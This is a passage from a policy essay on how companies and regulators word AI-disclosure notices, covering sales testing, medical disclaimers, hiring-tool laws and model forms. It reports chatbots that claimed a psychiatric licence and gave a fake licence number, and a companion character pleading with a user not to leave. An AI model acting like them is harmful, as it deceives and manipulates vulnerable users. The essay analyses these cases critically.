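- the election, referendum or law it concerns, if any;
- a statement that the publisher targeted it at particular people, if so;
- a fuller notice, or a clear pointer to one, covering matters such as how much the sponsor paid.

The reader already learns from the first two items that somebody wants to influence her, and who it is. An equivalent for Mia might be "This is an AI sales assistant for our company. It recommends only our policies." Article 50(1) requires neither sentence.

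The regulation also requires sponsors to supply correct information, and publishers must take an advertisement down if they can't promptly fix missing or wrong information. Publishers must keep the fuller notices for seven years, and the regulation provides for a public database of online political advertisements. The Commission sets the format of the labels, so sponsors have much less control over how they look than companies have over chatbot notices.

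### Why a purpose notice gives companies more room

An identity notice contains one fact that is easy to check. Mia's purpose is harder to define, and the insurer can describe it in several defensible ways. "Mia is here to help you find the right cover" and "Mia recommends only our policies, and we judge it by sales" could both be true of the same chatbot, but a customer is likely to draw quite different conclusions from them.

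A company would also have a strong reason to choose a vague purpose notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the purpose notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The researchers worry that this could deter governments from using chatbots for honest public information. A commercial company would face the same reaction if it were frank, and a vague notice would let it avoid most of it while appearing more open than its competitors. The researchers wrote the notice that halved persuasion and included the chatbot's instructions in it, but no company would choose to publish the sentence about concealing the chatbot's intentions.

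Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose notices should be binding and auditable. A binding notice would make the insurer answerable if Mia did something other than what the notice claimed. An auditable one would let an inspector compare it with the chatbot's instructions, including earlier versions, which would stay on record as the fuller notices for political advertisements do.

Reading the instructions may not be enough for such an audit. The insurer could test ten versions of Mia, all with the instruction "help the customer", and keep the one that sold most, without ever telling Mia to push the expensive policies. An inspector who read only the instructions would find nothing wrong with a notice that promised help, so she would also have to ask how the insurer chose that version.

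## What companies do when the wording is theirs

Companies often show different versions of a screen to random groups of visitors, a method called A/B testing, and keep the version with the best sales, sign-up or retention figures. An insurer that tests ten versions of Mia and keeps the one that sells best can choose its notice the same way. If the law requires only that a notice be present, the company can keep whichever version with a notice performs best. That version is likely to have a notice that customers barely react to, even if nobody at the company wants to deceive them.

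### How testing selects a weak notice

Suppose the insurer tests its three notices on similar groups of customers. The figures are invented, and the last row covers the chat before the law required a notice.

| Version | Purchases per 1,000 chats | Customers who know that Mia is software |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence at the top | 44 | 92% |
| Mia's greeting and photograph | 48 | 83% |
| Grey line under the message box | 50 | 73% |
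| No notice | 50 | 70% |

The manager running the test sees only purchases, because the website records them automatically. To learn what customers know, the insurer would have to pay for a survey. So she picks the grey line, which puts the required words on the page without reducing sales. The law has raised the share of customers who know about Mia by 3 points, compared with the 22 points the plain sentence would have added.

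If an inspector rejects the grey line as too faint, the insurer will switch to the greeting, and 83% of customers will know about the AI, which is an improvement. But the next test will probably compare greetings with a bigger photograph or a shorter mention of AI, and the manager will again choose by sales, so each round moves the notice towards the weakest form the rule allows.

A company that judged notices by sales would probably drop the most informative ones early. The purpose notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, for example, halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

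The insurer needs about 20,000 chats per version to reliably detect the difference between 44 and 50 purchases, and about 180,000 to detect the difference between 48 and 50. Only large platforms, or suppliers that run chat windows for many companies, have enough traffic to test wording this finely. Smaller companies choose by taste or copy others.

The argument also assumes that customers buy less when they know about the AI, as they did in Luo and colleagues' sales calls. Where customers like AI, the same tests would favour a large, boastful notice. A two-week test also misses cancellations by customers who buy the wrong cover and leave a year later, so an insurer that also counted later cancellations and complaints might keep the plain sentence.

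Companies rarely publish such tests. The closest example is the Chinese freight platform that adopted a more human-sounding voice after Xu and colleagues showed that the voice recovered the responses lost to disclosure. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the notices the public sees. An outsider may find a weakly framed notice or none at all, and neither necessarily breaks the law.

### Medical disclaimers that shrank or moved

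The clearest trend is in the warnings that chatbots add to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted an answer as carrying a disclaimer only if it said the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

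The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a weak baseline. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and the models from Google and Anthropic gave them in about 2% of answers.

The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models, but the second figure doesn't match their own results for each model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which puts the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%. The decline within OpenAI's GPT-4o is easier to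 trust. The May 2024 version added disclaimers to 11.7% of its mammogram answers, August's to 1.7% and November's to none.

Omitting the warning broke no disclosure law that the researchers cite, and it is unclear whether anyone decided to do it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters prefer answers without a warning, training will remove it, much as A/B testing removes a prominent notice. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may favour fluency and engagement, but they had no access to the companies' internal information.

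Models that read the images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers, so a more innocent explanation may be that developers thought better models needed fewer. The researchers object that even an accurate model doesn't replace a doctor. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, which return the answer without the app around it, so their data would not include a standing line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Some of the caution may have moved from the answers to lines like that. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show what current ones do.

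Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are an example of framing by placement. According to *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a Guardian investigation reprinted by the Irish Examiner, people who searched for medical advice saw no disclaimer with the first summary. They saw one only after clicking "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type. It told them to consult a professional and warned that "AI responses may include mistakes".

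The reporters described a screen but gave no counts. Google did not dispute the placement or type size, but replied that the summaries often urge people to seek medical attention when appropriate. This is a fair point, because "see a doctor today" in the first paragraph may help a reader more than a general warning at the end. Neither Google nor the reporters said how often summaries give such advice. Sonali Sharma, who led the study of disclaimers, told the newspaper that a summary that feels complete discourages people from clicking further, so the readers it reassures most are the least likely to reach the warning.

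### Meta's label and the people who complained

Complaints, as well as sales figures, can put pressure on wording. Meta adopted its "Made with AI" label after recommendations from its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's content decisions, but complaints soon led it to switch to "AI info", as PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta's explanation that the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations and didn't always provide enough context".

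That reason is legitimate for lightly edited pictures, but the pressure came from the people who post pictures. They notice at once when a label makes them less credible, and they complain. Viewers who would have learned something from a clear label don't know what they missed. Complaints can therefore lead companies to weaken the wording, as sales figures can, even when each complaint is justified.

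Meta also decides where the label goes. According to its help page on advertisements, the "AI info" label for ads made or significantly edited with AI appears on the "About this ad" screen, which users open from a three-dot menu, and only sometimes next to the word "Sponsored". In another version of the page, the label for ads made with Meta's own tools stays in the menu unless the picture contains a photorealistic human generated by AI. Meta may reasonably think that an invented person misleads viewers more than an invented background. Still, viewers who don't open the menu aren't told that the background was made with AI, and the advertisers who pay Meta have little reason to object to a label in the menu. This placement is a form of framing, but the help pages alone don't show whether it breaks any rule.

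### Hiring notices in New York City

Researchers have searched systematically for notices under one AI disclosure law, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to tell the applicants, and to publish a yearly audit of whether the tool selects people at different rates by sex and race.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. The students looked for notices and audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

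The researchers explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software, give its scores different weight, and correctly reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation, in which an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether one was required, "null compliance".

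Companies that provide chatbots have a similar freedom to judge whether their AI is obvious, although in Europe they must be able to prove that it is. New York's problem is worse because a job applicant can't see the screening software, while an inspector can see a chatbot that has no notice.

Employers put the notices they did post in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and PDF files, often among diversity statements and privacy notices. Students looking for a notice clicked through an average of 17 pages, and many gave up. Only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used. One employer published an audit with a long statement that the law didn't cover its tool.

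The students didn't apply for jobs, so the study would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants afterwards, which the law allows. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates.

Some employers apparently withheld audits that could hurt them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. That would be deliberate non-compliance, but the researchers could not tell which missing audits this explained. The highest possible fine for non-compliance was about $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing unequal selection rates could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more.

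Other employers lawfully avoided the duty. One told the researchers it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, although the city had not yet taken any enforcement action.

The New York State Comptroller, whose auditors had better access, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to report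 issues with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

These findings come closer to showing non-compliance than anything else in this section, though they concern the published audits more than the notices to applicants. They also show why a company might not worry much about a weak notice. The enforcer waits for complaints, most of which never reach it, so it will seldom learn of such a notice. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

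### Companion apps and a chatbot that claimed a licence

The closest thing to a field audit for chatbots is a study of companion apps, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). It examined the five apps the researchers judged to have the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 one researcher recorded a scripted tour of each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription. Two others then marked every dark pattern (a design that steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make) and every human-like feature.

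They recorded 100 cases of manipulative choices, 171 instances of human-like design, and 87 cases of missing, unclear, delayed, false or misleading information, most of them about prices and features. Paradot's characters have a job and a home city. When a researcher told a Nomi character that they would delete the app, it answered "Wait, please don't go!" Linky lets users chat with both people and AI characters, and its notifications don't make clear whether a person or an AI character sent the message.

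That last finding is most relevant here, because Linky's users may not know whether they are talking to a machine. But Rauh and colleagues did not count AI notices, so their results describe the surroundings in which a notice would appear. They worked from Ireland before Article 50 applied, so the results can't show a breach of it.

A lawsuit in Pennsylvania bears more directly on whether a disclaimer is adequate. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk to AI characters (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). A state investigator had chatted with a character called Emilie, whose description, according to Deseret News (2026), read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The state counted about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by mid-April. Levy (2026),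 in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, reported the allegation that the chatbot told the investigator it held a licence in the state. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* adds that the state accuses the company's chatbots of giving a fake licence number.

The company defends itself by pointing to its disclaimers. The Next Web reports that the company's terms of service warn users that characters are not real people and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. The company also says that every chat prominently reminds users that what a character writes is fiction. If so, it did more than the European Commission's minimum, under which a sentence in the terms is not enough on its own.

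Television viewers don't need a warning that the surgeon in a drama is an actor, and many people on a role-playing site know what they are doing. But someone who is depressed and opens a chat with a "doctor of psychiatry" may want treatment rather than a story. The banner labels the character as fictional, but the character then assures her that it is licensed. Rewording the banner wouldn't fix this, because the company's own system contradicts it in the part of the screen she is reading.

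Pennsylvania is suing under the Medical Practice Act, which bans practising medicine without a licence and doesn't require the state to show what users understood or that anyone suffered harm. A court could therefore order the company to stop its characters from claiming licences without ruling on whether the disclaimers were good enough. Governor Josh Shapiro nonetheless presented the case as one about disclosure, saying, "Pennsylvanians deserve to know who — or what — they are interacting with online" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026).

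The problem extends beyond Character.AI. In June 2026, reporters at Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania newsroom, found that chatbots on five websites claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). Their test did not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such claims.

### Companies that disclose without being pushed

Some companies inform people before the law requires it. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up that makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, nine months before Article 50 applied, eight staff members went through the AI Act's requirements in a workshop. The company then checked whether its chatbot met Article 50(1).

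It judged that the chatbot already did. The feature's name alluded to a well-known chatbot, an AI icon appeared next to it, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes and advised users to check the results. Nobody changed the product. The check took about two hours, and most of the work was writing down what was already there.

This counts against the idea that companies disclose as little as they can. Staff rated the AI notice useful and easy because it served users, and they were much less keen on paperwork for auditors. But the start-up had little to gain from hiding its AI, since its business customers buy the software partly for what the AI does. The opening message also told users they remained responsible for their decisions, which protects the company as well as informing users.

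The start-up checked whether the notice was present but didn't ask users what they had understood. The notice would probably have passed most inspections and may well have worked, but the start-up's record doesn't establish whether it did. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he was studying a process he was responsible for, although his co-author had no connection with the firm.

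Their findings suggest that notices are also weak because companies don't know what the law requires. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Seven of the eight agreed that governance work competes with product improvements for time. New York's employers also had little guidance and no court decisions on how to present their notices. A company that copies the first acceptable wording it finds may be confused or short of time, and a clearer standard would help it without the threat of a fine.

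Concealment can also damage a company's reputation, as people's reactions showed in Long and colleagues' experiment when they learned late that AI had written health posts. Google has removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, though the report on its disclaimers doesn't establish why. The risk is larger for a famous company than for a small insurer that discloses its AI use in an inconspicuous line of grey text.

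### No audit of chatbot notices yet

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published audit of how many company chatbots display the notice required by Article 50 or the American companion laws, or of how many users understand it. The laws produce few records that would help. New York's law doesn't require companies to report anything, and California's annual reports start only in July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Lawsuits may produce some evidence sooner, since California lets people who suffer harm sue the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

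The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised clients covered by New York's law to decide whether to give the notice in speech or in writing, how to make it clear and conspicuous, and how often to give it, with no more than three hours between notices. Companies are making these choices now, and they could use sales tests to do so.

The selection argument is therefore still a prediction about chatbots, but an audit could contradict it. If the argument is right, notices should become fainter over time on websites that test their screens heavily, and should be weakest where customers dislike AI and the company earns money from each conversation. Notices on small companies' sites should vary more and drift less. Large companies also attract the most attention from regulators and journalists, which gives them a reason to keep notices prominent. So finding prominent notices on the biggest platforms would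 not by itself refute the argument for the thousands of companies that get less scrutiny.

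## Notices written by regulators

If companies tend to weaken the notices they write, a regulator could write a standard sentence or symbol itself, and either require every company to use it or offer legal protection to those that do. Sales tests would then no longer influence the wording, but the quality of the notice would depend on how well the regulator drafted and tested it. Two American projects, on bank privacy notices and mortgage papers, show how much careful testing can improve a notice and what people still misunderstand afterwards.

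### The bank privacy form

Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, American banks must tell customers how they share personal information and let them opt out of some of the sharing. Banks at first wrote these notices themselves, often copying sample clauses regulators had published to show how much detail the law required. In 2004 several federal agencies hired Kleimann Communication Group, a firm that designs and tests documents, to develop a better form. The work took 16 months. Patrick's *Model privacy notice for US financial industry based on user research* lists two focus groups of ten people, preference tests with seven, a trial run with four and usability tests with 35 people in five cities.

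Two findings from this phase shaped the form, according to slides from the Interagency Notice Research Project (2006). People assumed that all documents called "privacy policy" or "privacy notice" said the same thing, so the new title was a question about what this particular bank did with their information. They also needed to know why they were getting the notice before they could understand the details. The form therefore opened with an explanation that federal law lets customers limit some sharing and requires the bank to describe its practices. A table then listed the reasons financial companies can share information, whether this bank shared it for each reason, and whether the customer could limit that sharing.

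Levy and Hastak (2008), in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, interviewed 1,032 people in shopping malls in five cities to compare this form with three others. One alternative put the same information in prose. Another was typical of the banks' own notices and opened with a strong assurance that the bank protects customers' information. The third consisted only of the regulators' sample clauses.

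Each person saw one format. They read the notices of two invented banks, said which they would choose if the products and interest rates were identical, and explained why. They then did the same with a third bank in the comparison. They could see the notices throughout. The first two columns of results below come from the first pair of banks, and the results for the second pair were similar. The third column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

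| Format | Chose the bank that shared less, for a correct reason | Gave a reason that wasn't in the notice | Right minus wrong answers on what the banks share after all opt-outs | Found how to contact the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New form with table | 40.6% | 16.5% | −5 points | 58% |
| Same content in prose | 21.1% | 22.6% | −30 points | 59% |
| Typical bank notice | 12.0% | 29.8% | −50 points | 63% |
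| Regulators' sample clauses | 25.9% | 15.1% | −25 points | 76% |

The table nearly doubled the share of sound reasons compared with prose, and more than tripled it compared with a typical bank notice. Levy and Hastak attribute this to the complete list of possible kinds of sharing. Most people know little about what banks do with personal data, so they need to see what a bank could do before they can tell that one bank does less than another.

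Even with the table, about six in ten people did not give a sound reason of this kind, and wrong answers still slightly outnumbered right ones on the hardest question. In this test, the banks that offered more opt-outs also shared more data after customers had used all of them. Among people who chose such a bank because of the opt-outs, only 17% liked the idea of banks sharing their data with outside companies, compared with 32% of those who chose a higher-sharing bank for other reasons. Many of the people drawn by the opt-outs probably wanted more privacy but picked a bank that gave them less.

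The short sample clauses did best, ahead of the longer form, when people only had to look something up. People rated all four formats about equally easy to read and use, so a bank would not have identified the one that did worst by asking customers whether its notice was clear.

The industry complained about the length of the new form. The agencies cut it to two sides of one sheet and moved the opt-out form to the first page, according to Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice*, which reports a further round of testing. The final form is optional, but a bank that uses it properly is treated as meeting the law's content requirements for the notice.

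### The combined mortgage forms

American home buyers used to receive overlapping disclosure forms under two laws, passed in 1968 and 1974. Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, to combine the forms. The CFPB tested drafts in ten rounds of interviews, then compared the old and new forms in an experiment described in Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013).

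In May and June 2013, 858 people in 20 places each spent about an hour with either the old or the new forms. They compared the estimates for two loans, answered questions about one estimate, and then checked it against the final papers, which had different terms. Overall, people using the old forms answered 59.3% of 39 questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for people using the new ones. People with no recent experience of a mortgage scored 73.5% with the new forms, higher than the 62.9% that experienced borrowers scored with the old ones.

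The average hides large differences between questions. Closing costs, in the last row, are the fees due when the loan is completed.

| Question about | Correct with old forms | Correct with new forms |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount in the first estimate | 60.5% | 99.1% |
| Total monthly payment, comparing two loans | 49.5% | 86.3% |
| Cost of refinancing | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Principal and interest payment in the final papers | 14.5% | 43.0% |
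| Closing costs in the first estimate | 86.2% | 46.3% |

The CFPB's new mortgage form had been through ten rounds of interviews, but in a larger experiment people answered questions about closing costs much less accurately with it than with the forms it was meant to replace. The CFPB worked out why, changed the form and tested the change in another round of interviews before issuing the rule. Without the experiment, the mistake could have reached borrowers nationwide.

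The old papers were official too and included a "uniform settlement statement" that federal law required, yet people still got about four questions in ten wrong. The regulators' sample clauses for banks did only slightly better than prose. The improvement came from redesigning the notices and testing them on people, not from having a regulator write them.

Both experiments also made comprehension easier than it is in everyday life. Participants had time set aside to read the documents and could look up the answers. Kleimann Communication Group notes that the mortgage results may not hold in noisier settings without a supervisor. The tests mainly covered understanding, which is one of the six steps between displaying a notice and using it, so the results do not show whether a customer would notice a line under a chat window.

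A table would do little for an identity notice, which contains a single fact, but it could do more for a purpose notice. A regulator might set the same few questions for every company chatbot and leave the company to fill in the answers. Mia's form could read "Recommends other companies' policies: no", "Company judges it by sales: yes" and "A person checks its answers: no". The insurer could not then leave out the awkward facts or replace them with "Mia is here to help". As with the bank form, customers would also learn that the answers might be different on other chatbots' forms.

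### The European AI label

The EU has official symbols for AI-generated content but none for chatbots. The European Commission's 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers three free icons built around the capital letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", one adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for other text or an interactive layer. Companies may use these icons or design an equivalent.

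An equivalent label must have "AI" as its main visual element. People must be able to recognise it without clicking, and it must sit where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner of a picture. The company chooses the size, colour and typeface, provided that the label stays readable, so it still controls part of the framing.

User tests in several EU countries covered how well people noticed and understood the icons, whether they trusted them, and how authentic the content seemed. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, so the code adopted separate icons for generated and modified content. The code gives no sample sizes or comprehension rates, but states that the findings and method will be made public. Some of the evidence is participants' own view that the added words made the label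 less ambiguous, and ratings of that kind did not distinguish between the four bank notices.

Separate icons partly solve the problem with Meta's "Made with AI" label, which put a retouched photograph in the same category as a generated one. "Modified" still covers both an extended background and a swapped face. The code encourages companies to add a second layer that readers can open to see what the AI changed, but the Trusting News experiments suggest that many readers would not open it.

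AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label is often uninformative and can mislead people about how the content was made. In its contribution to the code, AlgoSoc warned that people may assume that a human made anything without a label. It proposed a kind of quality label that would describe how AI was used and what safeguards were in place, and called for any label to be tested with users before it was introduced.

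The European Commission prefers standard labels for chatbots too, because they are easier to recognise and understand. But there is no official chatbot label, which is probably why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the badge for generated content.

### Exact words and sizes in China and the United States

China has gone further with its labelling rules for AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory national standard that defines "clear" in measurable terms. A visible text label must combine "AI", or the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, with a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture, the height of the letters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side. A label at the start of a video must stay up for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

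A picture seven centimetres wide on a phone would therefore need letters at least 3.5 millimetres high, which an inspector can check with a ruler. That rules out most small grey type. But this check covers only the second step, noticing, and people who hear four beeps will learn nothing unless somebody has told them what the beeps mean. The European code is more cautious on this point and requires companies that use a tone instead of a spoken notice to explain the tone to the public.

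American states have prescribed exact wording mainly for political advertising. Since 2024 Florida has required some political advertisements that use AI to carry the words "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". In a video, the notice must take up at least 4% of the picture's height.

New York also considered a script for companion chatbots. One Senate bill would have required a notice, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, that the companion "is a computer program and not a human being" and "is unable to feel human emotion". Higley's account of the state's reminders uses the last phrase, but the law in force does not. The enacted text, in the New York Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires only a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the user "is not communicating with a human", and leaves the words, type size and tone to the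 company. Besides the three-hourly reminders, it requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not appear more than once a day.

A companion app could therefore use "I may not be human, but I'm always here for you" as its notice. The rejected script would have ruled out that wording in the notice, but the chatbot could still have sent the same sentence a moment later.

### One text for many settings

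A fixed sentence has to suit every company that uses it. The New York script might have told a lonely user something useful about her companion, but an insurance customer has little need to know that Mia cannot feel emotion. Although the European code's label is only two letters long, the code still needed separate provisions for films and satire, audio, live video, very short texts, and training videos that only employees see.

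Fixed wording also becomes outdated. The EU's AI Office will review the code at least every two years and can propose updates, which is fairly quick, but wording in a statute stays until the legislature changes it. If a notice set by statute names a technology or warns about a fault that newer systems no longer have, companies will have to keep printing it.

A standard design is easier to recognise but perhaps also easier to ignore. A regulator could vary the design occasionally, as tobacco regulators rotate their health warnings, but that would make it somewhat harder to recognise.

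Companies also influence the text of these notices because they take part in the drafting. More than 187 people from industry, academia, civil society and governments worked on the European code. In the United States, industry comments led the agencies to shorten the privacy form. The change may well have helped customers too, and the agencies tested the shorter version. But a company that can't pick the wording that sells best still has a reason to lobby for a notice that has little effect on its sales.

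A company can still change what surrounds a notice written by a regulator. The French cookie banners showed that people respond very differently to the same text when the buttons around it change, so a rule that fixed Mia's sentence without mentioning her photograph would leave the insurer much of its freedom.

### What people infer from a compulsory notice

People may also infer more from a mandatory notice than it states. In *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures*, Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein (2019) argue that this can happen when people misjudge why the notice is required. Lawmakers may require a company to disclose an ingredient because it is harmful, because they think people have a right to know what they are buying, or because an interest group pushed for it. A consumer who assumes the first motive will conclude that the product is dangerous. Bar-Gill and colleagues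 offer survey evidence that people do this, and apply the argument to labels on genetically modified food.

People can make the same mistake about an AI notice. A customer who sees an official symbol beside Mia might conclude that the authorities have found insurance chatbots unreliable, but Article 50 requires the notice however accurate the chatbot is. The European code states that its label is meant to show that content is artificial, not how trustworthy it is, but people who see the label will not have read the code. The experiments in which AI labels made true headlines seem less accurate suggest that many people take the label as a sign of unreliability.

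It is less clear that the legal requirement adds to the effect. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when disclosure was voluntary, which suggests that people react mainly to the AI. An experiment could separate these effects by showing everyone the same sentence about Mia and telling only half of them that the law requires it. If that half trusted her less, the mandate would be causing the false inference.

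The notice can also correct the inference by stating why it is there. The bank form did this with its opening lines on federal law, and the equivalent for Mia would be "EU law requires this notice on AI chats." The added line might also make the notice look like a formality and lead people to skip it, so a regulator would need to test it.

Required notices can also crowd out more useful information. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* that people have limited attention, so whatever a message puts first displaces something else. They say this can distort choices even when every statement is true and the reader is rational, whether the message is a company's boast or a warning required by lawmakers. For most of the insurer's customers, it probably matters more that Mia sells only one company's policies than that she is software. A rule that puts "You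 are interacting with an AI system" at the top pushes the more useful fact further down, or off the screen.

### Free speech in the United States

The American constitution also limits what governments can make companies say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertisements, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In 2018 the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres without a medical licence display a notice written by the state. Even an advertisement with a two-word slogan would have needed the 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages.

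A California law on election deepfakes required parodies to carry a label with set wording, in type at least as large as any other text in the video. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, partly because the label would have filled the whole screen of the parody in the case and obscured its message. A rule like China's, which ties the label's size to the picture's, would have left the parody visible.

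A seven-word identity notice on a commercial chatbot would probably survive a legal challenge because it is factual, short and hard to dispute. A company could more easily dispute "It is unable to feel human emotion", and more easily still a general warning that AI may manipulate people. A form with fixed questions falls somewhere in between. The insurer could hardly object to disclosing that Mia recommends only the insurer's own policies, but it might call "Company judges it by sales" a loaded description of ordinary business.

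### An optional model or a compulsory text

The two main ways to use a tested text are to offer it as an option and to require it. Banks that choose to use the privacy form get legal protection in return, while the rule described on the CFPB's *Know Before You Owe* page requires the mortgage forms.

An optional model notice helps companies that are unsure what the law requires or lack time to work it out, like the start-up that checked its chatbot notice in two hours. It also reduces the free speech problem, because nobody has to use the government's words. It does less to influence a company that has measured how many sales a clear notice loses. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 chats a year and earns €100 on each sale. In the invented sales test, the plain sentence brought in six fewer purchases per 1,000 chats than the grey line, so using it would lose the insurer 600 sales, or €60,000,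 a year. If the insurer expects a €500,000 fine for the grey line, switching to the model notice saves money only if the chance of being fined is above 12% a year. With enforcement as weak as New York City's, the insurer would keep the grey line.

Companies are also harder to compare when use of the form is optional. Everyone in the bank experiment compared banks that used the same format, and the table helped because its rows matched. A shared format matters little for a notice that only says "AI" but a lot for one that describes a chatbot's purpose. A compulsory form keeps the rows matched, but any mistake in it reaches everyone, as one about closing costs in the first version of the new mortgage estimate nearly did.

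The European code lies between the two, since companies that don't sign it have to justify their own labels. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the code is not a safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate companies that sign it. Using the icons does not prove compliance either, according to CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Authorities may, however, count adherence to the code in a company's favour when they set a fine.

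Optional guidance can become the standard in practice. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*, a page from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, calls the code an important reference for the regulator's dealings with companies. A bill would put ALIA in charge of these labels.

A chatbot rule could work similarly. The regulator would publish a tested identity notice, with fixed questions about purpose where those matter, and protect companies that use it unchanged in a suitable place. A company could use its own version if it showed that customers understood it at least as well. The insurer could then write to customers in its own voice and adapt the notice to a phone call or a small screen, but it could no longer justify the grey line with sales figures alone. The regulator would need to know how well its own notice informs people, because companies' versions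 would be compared with that result.

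## How a regulator could test a company's notice

Once a regulator has tested its own notice, it knows what share of people understand it and can base a requirement for companies on that share. It might require that the insurer's customers understand Mia's notice about as well as they understand the regulator's. This is a performance standard, which sets the result and lets the company choose the wording, placement and tone.

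### Rules that set a result

*Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), by the American law professor Lauren Willis, argues that consumer law should set targets for customers' comprehension, much as emissions limits cap pollution and leave the engineering to the company. Willis argues that companies now experiment so quickly that they can get around any rule about the design of a notice. A comprehension target would give them a reason to run those experiments for the customer's benefit.

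*Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, gives an example from American banking. A new rule stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on card payments and cash withdrawals unless the customer had opted in. Many banks then aimed confusing and persistent marketing at customers who had paid such fees before. Large numbers of customers opted in, and many low-income customers ended up no better off.

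The US Food and Drug Administration already applies a performance standard to certain drugs, requiring a trial showing that real customers understand the directions for use before a company can sell them widely without a prescription. Willis and colleagues propose a similar standard for financial products. In "confusion audits", independent experts would test a random sample of a firm's customers on the key facts, and a "confusion cap" would limit the share who get those facts wrong.

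With a cap, the insurer's manager could no longer choose the grey line just because it sold best in the sales test. She would have to find out which versions customers understand and choose the best seller among those.

Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, propose letting customers' mistakes determine what the notice contains. Large companies would regularly survey customers about what they think their contract says. Terms that match or beat the typical customer's expectations would need no notice. A term worse than most customers expect would bind them only if the company put it in a standard warning box, and independent testing would have to show that most people who read the box understood it.

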